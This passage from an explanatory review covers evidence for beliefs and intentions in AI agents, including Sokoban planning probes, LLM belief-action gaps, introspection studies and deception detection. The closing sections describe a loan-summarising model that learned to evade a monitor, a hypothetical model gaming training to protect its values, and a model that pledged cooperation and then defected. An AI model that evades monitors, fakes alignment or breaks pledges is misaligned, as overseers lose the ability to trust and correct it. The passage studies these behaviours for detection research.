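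Before the tie is broken, the strength of a route in the memory is roughly an estimate of the route's value, not a probability, because targets spread positive numbers back along a route and obstacles spread negative ones. The estimate is imperfect because each move slightly reduces the agent's reward, yet longer routes don't have lower numbers. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network finishes connecting it first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An observer could fit a probe that turns these numbers into a well-calibrated probability, such as 0.8, but this would be the observer's confidence about which route the agent will choose.

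Some plans don't enter the competition straight away. If two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, separate long-term numbers store the later move until the earlier one is over, so the agent can keep one plan for later while it carries out another. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained independently.

### Predicting actions without reading a plan

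If decoded plans guide an agent, they should also help observers predict its actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this on four Sokoban agents in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC has the same design as Bush and colleagues' agent. IMPALA has no model and no built-in means of planning. A separate network had to predict all of an agent's next five moves. Access to MuZero's internal plan raised the network's accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

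Chung and colleagues point out that this moderate gain could mean that the activity contains a plan, or just that it describes the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Since IMPALA gained too, the improvement for DRC is weak evidence of planning. The interventions on DRC agents are much stronger evidence.

Observers can also predict an agent by simulating it. When Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA in an accurate learned model of the game, they predicted these agents' moves even better than they had predicted the explicit planners' moves from their plans. An accurate forecast of an agent's actions therefore needn't come from anything that resembles an intention. When the researchers made the learned models inaccurate, predictions of moves generally suffered less for the agents with explicit plans. This makes sense if the plans guide the agents, because an agent will then follow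 its plan even when the plan is based on a mistake.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Internal activity didn't improve these predictions for DRC or IMPALA, and they suggest that the agents may ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect reward. This is a little surprising for DRC, since Bush and colleagues could decode whether their agent would step on any given square. The five-move limit may explain the difference, because the plan in Bush and colleagues' agent seemed to contain little information about timing. The amount of training may also explain it, since Chung and colleagues' agent had only a tenth as much.

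### Other agents and a failed intervention

Bush and colleagues obtained similar results with Sokoban agents that had one or nine layers, and with an agent that had no recurrent connections. The evidence was weaker in a small version of Pac-Man. Probes couldn't decode the agent's whole future path, but they had some success with its next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a pill or to a ghost the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed from moment to moment. The researchers concluded that the concepts they probed for only correlated with the ones the agent used to plan. They report no interventions on the Pac-Man agent.

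The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to apply the method to two agents heading for goals at the end of three corridors. Neither agent could see the other's goal. A probe of one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would take, with an F1 score that rose from 0.344, chance level, to 0.903 after five steps. But adding the probe's weights to the memory changed the agent's next move only slightly and didn't affect its later behaviour. According to the post, the pattern that best predicts the partner's corridor may not be the one the policy uses. The agent may also have made little use of the information, since its own goal was fixed and its partner's corridor mattered only for avoiding collisions. The two agents also shared weights, so a probe might exploit what they had in common instead of anything one had inferred by watching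 the other.

The same post reports that adding a pattern for "dish" to the memory of one agent in a team playing Overcooked lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell why. A drop in score shows that the intervention had an effect. To support a claim about plans, the intervention should make the agent do the particular thing that the altered plan represents.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes networks that first learn to predict recorded sequences of observations and actions. Probes can decode the subgoal behind a sequence, and a separate controller can redirect the agent mid-episode with a code for "go to blue". This shows that the network can carry out a subgoal once it has one, but not how it would select one by itself, because the code came from the controller.

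In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned. The teams had neither internet access nor Bush and colleagues' results. On average they recovered 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. They did better at decoding future actions than at steering the agent, and they missed that its plans grow both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This is a useful check on the analysis but weaker than an independent replication, because Chung co-wrote the original paper and the training data for the teams' language models might have included it.

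### Commitment, ends and side effects

The Sokoban agent's plan guides its actions, since changing the plan changes what the agent does. The agent can also revise its plan. When Bush and colleagues added a wall that blocked a box's planned route, the agent found another route. When it had planned to push two boxes to the same target, it reassigned one of them to a different target. These are selected examples, so they don't show how reliably the agent revises its plans.

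It is harder to show that the plan resists reconsideration. Bush and colleagues sometimes removed a wall after the agent had started, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three of their five examples and kept to its original plan in the other two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. That would be a simple form of commitment, but the agent might instead have failed to register the gap, since walls never disappeared during its training. Researchers could test between these explanations by varying how much shorter the new route is, as in the test of the delivery robot's commitment.

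Taufeeque and colleagues' erasure experiment shows that the network depends on stored plans, but it doesn't settle whether the network is committed to them. On difficult levels the network may need several moves to complete its search, so erasing its memory could destroy unfinished calculations as well as decisions. MuZero's plans predicted its moves well even though it searches again before every move, so a plan can predict what an agent will do without the agent being committed to it.

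The steering experiments don't show that a planted plan lasts, either. Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" weights at every step and the direction until the agent had followed it. A better test of commitment would be to alter the plan once, with the two paths equally long, and check whether the agent still took the planted path ten moves later. If it returned to its old plan at once, the planted state would be more like a temporary outside influence than an intention.

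There is better evidence that the agent distinguishes ends from means. When a wall blocked a box's route, the agent typically kept the same target and changed the route. Bush and colleagues also tested the network on levels with boxes and targets but no agent, and it still planned routes between them. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, plans for the boxes come first, and the network partly copies the agent's path from them. One would expect this if the agent walks where it does to move the boxes. A probe alone can't show that the agent's path depends on the plans for the boxes, because it could assign a probability of 0.9 to both "a box will reach this target" and "I will cross this square".

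The experiments provide less evidence about side effects. The agent will often cross a blue square on its way to a box. If an accurate prediction of this were an intention, the agent would intend to stand on blue, just as the delivery robot would intend to mark the floor. But the agent's plan probably represents only the square and not its colour, so a fair test needs a side effect that the agent does represent. Researchers could make a lamp light up in the agent's view whenever it pushes a box, and then disconnect the lamp. If the agent had learned to expect the light but its plan didn't change, the light was only a side effect.

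For now, we can reasonably say that the Sokoban agent intends to push a particular box along a particular route, if an intention is a state that guides action, leads the agent to work out how to achieve its goal, and changes when the route is blocked. If an intention must also persist when a slightly better option appears, nobody has yet shown that the agent has one.

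## Language models that can say what they believe and intend

Suppose engineers put a language model in charge of the delivery robot. It reads a log of recent obstructions and chooses a corridor. When they ask how likely the left corridor is to be blocked, it writes "20%", but a probe of its internal activity outputs 0.6. It then sends the robot right, on a detour so long that it makes sense only if the left corridor has at least a 0.8 probability of being blocked. The model's answer, the probe and the choice of route each point to a different credence.

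### Stated, decoded and acted-on beliefs

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared the three in games with known answers. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all of which have downloadable weights. In each round of the simplest game, the model and an opponent choose A or B at the same time, and the opponent follows fixed probabilities that the model has to infer. The other games were a three-player version of poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which everyone except one player knows a secret word and each player gives a one-word clue.

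The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it chose an action, and trained linear probes to decode the hidden facts from it. They also asked the model for the same facts in the same situation, and the probes were more accurate than its answers for four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word, which the researchers had to decode with a cruder method. A linear predictor trained on the raw game information did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which takes little more than counting. The predictor did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the network must have done some of the computation needed to find them.

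The decoded estimates were less accurate when the models had to combine inferences. When they only had to match the opponent's play to one of two described strategies, probes of the larger models identified the right strategy more than 75% of the time. When each type of opponent had separate strategies for red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. The estimates also responded less to new evidence in later rounds. In one prompt, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63, so each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 2.25, in any round. Llama's decoded odds moved by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones.

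The link from belief to action was weaker still. Sobotka and colleagues found that choosing the best action according to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For example, suppose the model scores 8 for playing A if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while it scores 4 and 6 for playing B. If the probe decodes a 0.7 chance that the opponent will play A, then the expected score is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.2$ for A and $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 6 = 4.6$ for B, so a model that plays B gives up 1.6.

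Part of the explanation is a bias towards the letter "A". Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was called "A", but much less when it was called "B". When the researchers swapped the labels, the bias followed the letter. Someone who inferred the model's belief from its choice of A would conclude that it expected the opponent to play A, when it may only have favoured the letter. This is another case of the umbrella problem, in which the desire is a preference for a letter, and few observers would think to include it.

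The gap may mean that the model believes the opponent will probably play A but fails to act on that belief. Alternatively, the model may have no such belief, and the network may only carry information from which a probe, trained on 2,600 labelled games, can calculate 0.7. In the simplest game, adding the probe's direction to the model's activity moved its play towards the choice that fit the altered belief in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. This gives some support to the second explanation. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate a linear probe can recover, whether or not the model uses it. They say this estimate need not be a belief in the philosophical sense, and it is a poor candidate for belief by the standard of use.

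In the condition with the hardest inference, the opponent's type was also the hardest to decode, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. It may have worked directly from the history and the payoffs without representing the type. But the models also failed to act on the probabilities they stated, which were measured without a probe, so probing doesn't fully explain the gap.

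The newer models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, mostly avoid the bias towards a letter. Acting on its own stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

### Maps and routes in a grid world

In the strategic games, the hidden facts are about someone else. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for both a model's representation of its surroundings and its plan. They gave gpt-oss 20B a text grid showing walls, a goal and the agent's position, and had it choose one move at a time.

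A two-layer probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares from the model's activity just before it began to reason, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, and often missed walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves made sense on its decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs and not from a lack of direction towards the goal.

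That inference needs some caution. A mistaken move has a fair chance of being correct on any map that puts the goal somewhere else, so some of the 57.9% is luck. About 87% of the model's moves also fitted the real grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded one. This is easy to explain, since the text of the grid stays in the model's input and the model can use it at any time. The decoded map may be a rough by-product of processing that text.

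The researchers looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use its early predictions to work out the later ones.

| What the researchers decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of squares | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to decode, but the map was harder to decode. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before reasoning, but all five moves were decoded correctly only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, though that is a low bar because paths contain long stretches of the same move. This is much weaker evidence of a plan than the Sokoban experiments provide. Replacing the model's activity in a single layer, at the positions the researchers had probed, also did not change its moves.

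A follow-up with some of the same researchers, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked the model's decision by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing a choice. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 early on to 0.92 near the end. The preferred move usually settled about halfway through, a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words) before the text announced a decision. The researchers call this moment "commitment", but they define it as the point after which the preference never changes again, so it can be identified only afterwards. A preference might stop changing only because nothing challenged it, and nobody tried offering the model a better route after it had settled.

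In the same study, researchers moved the first part of the reasoning from one decision into another, and the forced choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's activity gave them little control. The text can determine the move well before the model names it, because the text already contains the considerations that favour that move. For an agent like this, the written reasoning may be closer to a plan than anything a probe has found in a single layer. Even so, in three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way.

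### Plans that come before the words

A language model's words are also actions, and some need preparation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Before it wrote the line's first word, its activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, it ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

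"My line will end with 'rabbit'" is an own-action concept, and here an internal state both predicts the action and helps cause it. A state can also predict an action without helping to cause it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions in the network where researchers can decode the coming rhyme from positions where swapping in another rhyme changes the line.

An intention should also lead the agent to prepare for what it intends. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into a forward stage, which represents the target word, and a backward stage, which chooses intermediate words that make the target more likely. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the forward stage in the Qwen-3 models. In the larger ones, steering the features for a rhyme changed both the last word and the words before it. But when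 the researchers gave the changed earlier words to the same model without steering it, the model returned to its original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words evidently did little to prepare for the new ending. In Bratman's terms, the represented rhyme plays only part of an intention's role, because it guides the final word but doesn't lead the model to work out how to reach it.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

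People usually know what they are about to do without studying themselves. If language models had similar access to their own dispositions, their statements about their future actions would deserve more weight than an outsider's forecast.

*Looking Inward* (2024) gave the best-known early evidence that language models can predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of the answers they would give to hypothetical questions. Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples improved their predictions, even on types of question not included in the training. The fine-tuned models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour could.

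*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports an objection to this comparison. A model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and every model is most similar to itself. On this account, a model has no more insight into itself than it would have into an identical copy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds that the trained model may simulate its own response and report the result without representing its own states.

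Simulation isn't obviously a problem for the view that a model's predictions of its own actions are intentions. When Daniel is asked whether he will be at a wedding, he thinks about whether to go, and a model that predicts its action by running through the choice does something similar. But Daniel decides when he answers, and will then book a room, whereas a model that simulates its response to a hypothetical question hasn't decided anything. A later run may also start without any trace of the answer.

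The broadest recent test had discouraging results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behave on nine evaluations, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different conditions and compared these predictions with those from other sources.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
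|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking models about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than asking them about AI in general. Similarity between the models doesn't explain this, because on some of the evaluations most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Models did consistently give lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. When the researchers fine-tuned models on records of their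 own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanations help predict its other answers, and reports a more favourable result. For example, one model diagnoses a patient and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with or without the explanation. If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has removed a fifth of its errors. Across 18 models, explanations removed 11% to 37% of errors. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer also helped, but by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less.

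Mayne and colleagues take that difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. However, they drew the substitute explanations from other families of models, so the objection from similarity applies here too. Some explanations were also badly wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would avoid acting when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

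The two studies are compatible, because a model may be able to report some of what went into an answer it has just given, yet be poor at describing how it behaves in general. Training may also improve a model's reports about particular answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their response, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. The researchers don't claim that this involves introspection. They also gave a separate predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them improved on reading the transcript.

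Reports about present states raise the same doubts. Models can sometimes correctly report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets out a test in which other models guess the temperature from the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the model that wrote the text did no better than the others. Singh and colleagues examined a test in which models predict which of two conflicting beliefs is stronger inside them, for example that the capital of France is Paris or that it is Rome. Simple classifiers that received only the two names did at least as well as the models.

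Lindsey tested this more directly by planting a concept in a model's activity and asking whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues ran similar tests on four open models and added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering with their activity in those cases too, so they may detect only that something is unusual. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. That seems fair, but the results that favour privileged access are small or depend on special training.

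### Pledges, reasoning and later actions

A model's actions could match its stated intentions without introspection if stating an intention made the model act accordingly. In every run in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), versions of Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM expressed strong or absolute commitment to complying. Under pressure, they then failed to comply in 2.9%, 5.5% and 6.2% of runs respectively. Most of the pledges were therefore accurate, but because every run produced one, a pledge didn't help the operator predict which runs would end in noncompliance.

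*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a game in which two models can cooperate or defect. Gemini announced that it would cooperate in the next round and did. Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Claude may have lied, changed its mind, or written a sentence that never had any connection to its choice. It may also sometimes have misread what the options meant, since in another exchange it described mutual defection as cooperation. An observer who sees only the message and the move can't tell which of these explanations is right.

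A model's written reasoning gives an observer more evidence about what it believes and intends, but the reasoning can conflict with what the model does. For example, a model might reason that it could prevent training from removing its honesty by giving the expected answer instead of the one it believes is right. It might then appear to reject this idea but give the expected answer anyway.

If the thought influences the model's answer despite the dismissal, the model acts with the intention of protecting its honesty, and its written rejection of the thought is misleading. But the model may give the expected answer only because training rewards it, as it would have done if the thought had never come up. Following the behavioural test from Ward and colleagues, researchers could rerun the episode many times with a credible statement that the answer will have no effect on training. If the model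 then switched to the answer it believed right, protecting its honesty would be a likely reason for its original answer, although the statement would also remove the prospect of reward. Researchers could also delete the thought from the reasoning and see whether the answer changed, much as the grid-world researchers transplanted text.

### Whose beliefs they are

Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models represent the beliefs and goals of the people whose writing they imitate. To continue an essay by someone who thinks the earth is flat, a model has to keep track of what that person thinks. A probe might then decode "the earth is flat" from the model's activity, and the model might write the same sentence, but the belief would be the essayist's.

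A sceptic can argue that a language model itself believes nothing. Its basic training rewards it for predicting what someone would write next, and it can do this for any author. A novelist can also write convincingly as a flat-earther, but she has her own view of the earth's shape, which she relies on when she books a flight. According to the sceptic, the model has no such view of its own behind the characters it writes. On this view, the helpful assistant that most users meet is another character, which developers have trained the model to play by default.

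One reply is that imitating many authors requires knowledge that isn't specific to any one of them. A doctor's notes on a patient depend on both the doctor's beliefs and how the disease progresses. Representing the disease therefore helps a model predict the notes, and the model can use the same information when it writes as a nurse or a patient. This shared information is something like a novelist's own view, as distinct from the views of the characters, though training on text can't guarantee that it is true where most authors are wrong.

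A second reply concerns models that act. The model in charge of the delivery robot chooses a corridor, and that choice affects whether the parcel arrives. If the same information guides such choices whatever character the model is playing, we have a functional reason to call that information the system's belief. An interpretivist could go further and attribute beliefs to the character itself, provided that those beliefs predict enough of what the system does. The character would then have to stay stable. If changing the prompt makes the robot take a different corridor on the same evidence, it isn't clear that the same believer persists.

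Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that when a model describes its own conduct, it describes what AI assistants are generally like, in a slightly flattering way. This complicates relying on a model's statements, because they may be accurate about the assistant character but not about the model itself. If so, the stated, decoded and acted-on candidates may disagree because they concern different things, and we shouldn't average them as if they were three measurements of one credence.

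### What it takes to confirm a lie

These questions become practical when developers want to detect deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. When they label an example deceptive, they are making claims about both what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

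A model's false statement may be a mistake, so it is hard to establish that the model believes otherwise. A mismatch between what a model states and what a probe decodes is not enough. Sobotka and colleagues found such mismatches throughout their games, in answers to plain questions about the game that gave the models no evident reason to mislead the person asking. A detector based on mismatches would have flagged these answers as deceptive, when the models were probably just reporting poorly. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues show that a model that contradicts what it said in another context may be better described as honest in both, because the new context has apparently persuaded it. And if researchers obtain false statements by asking a model to play a deceptive character, it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just following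 instructions.

Establishing an intention to deceive is no easier. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect isn't trying to make them believe anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of criticising those applicants. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training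 was so narrow.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could ignore the model's intentions and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could train models to deceive, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be reacting to the name. They could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025, but expect it may not remain a complete solution. For example, labelling would be difficult if the reasoning contained both a motive and a rejection of it, as in the imagined case of the model protecting its honesty.

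A detector can't supply its own labels, so evidence of belief and intention has to come from elsewhere. Suppose the model in charge of the delivery robot tells a guard that the left corridor is clear. To test whether this is a lie, researchers could first check whether the model treats the corridor as blocked in everything else it does, such as choosing routes and warning other robots. They could then vary what the guard knows. If the model keeps saying the corridor is clear even to a guard standing in front of the obstruction, it probably has a bad habit. If it says so only to guards who might believe it, and only when their belief would help it achieve a goal, the case for a lie is much stronger.
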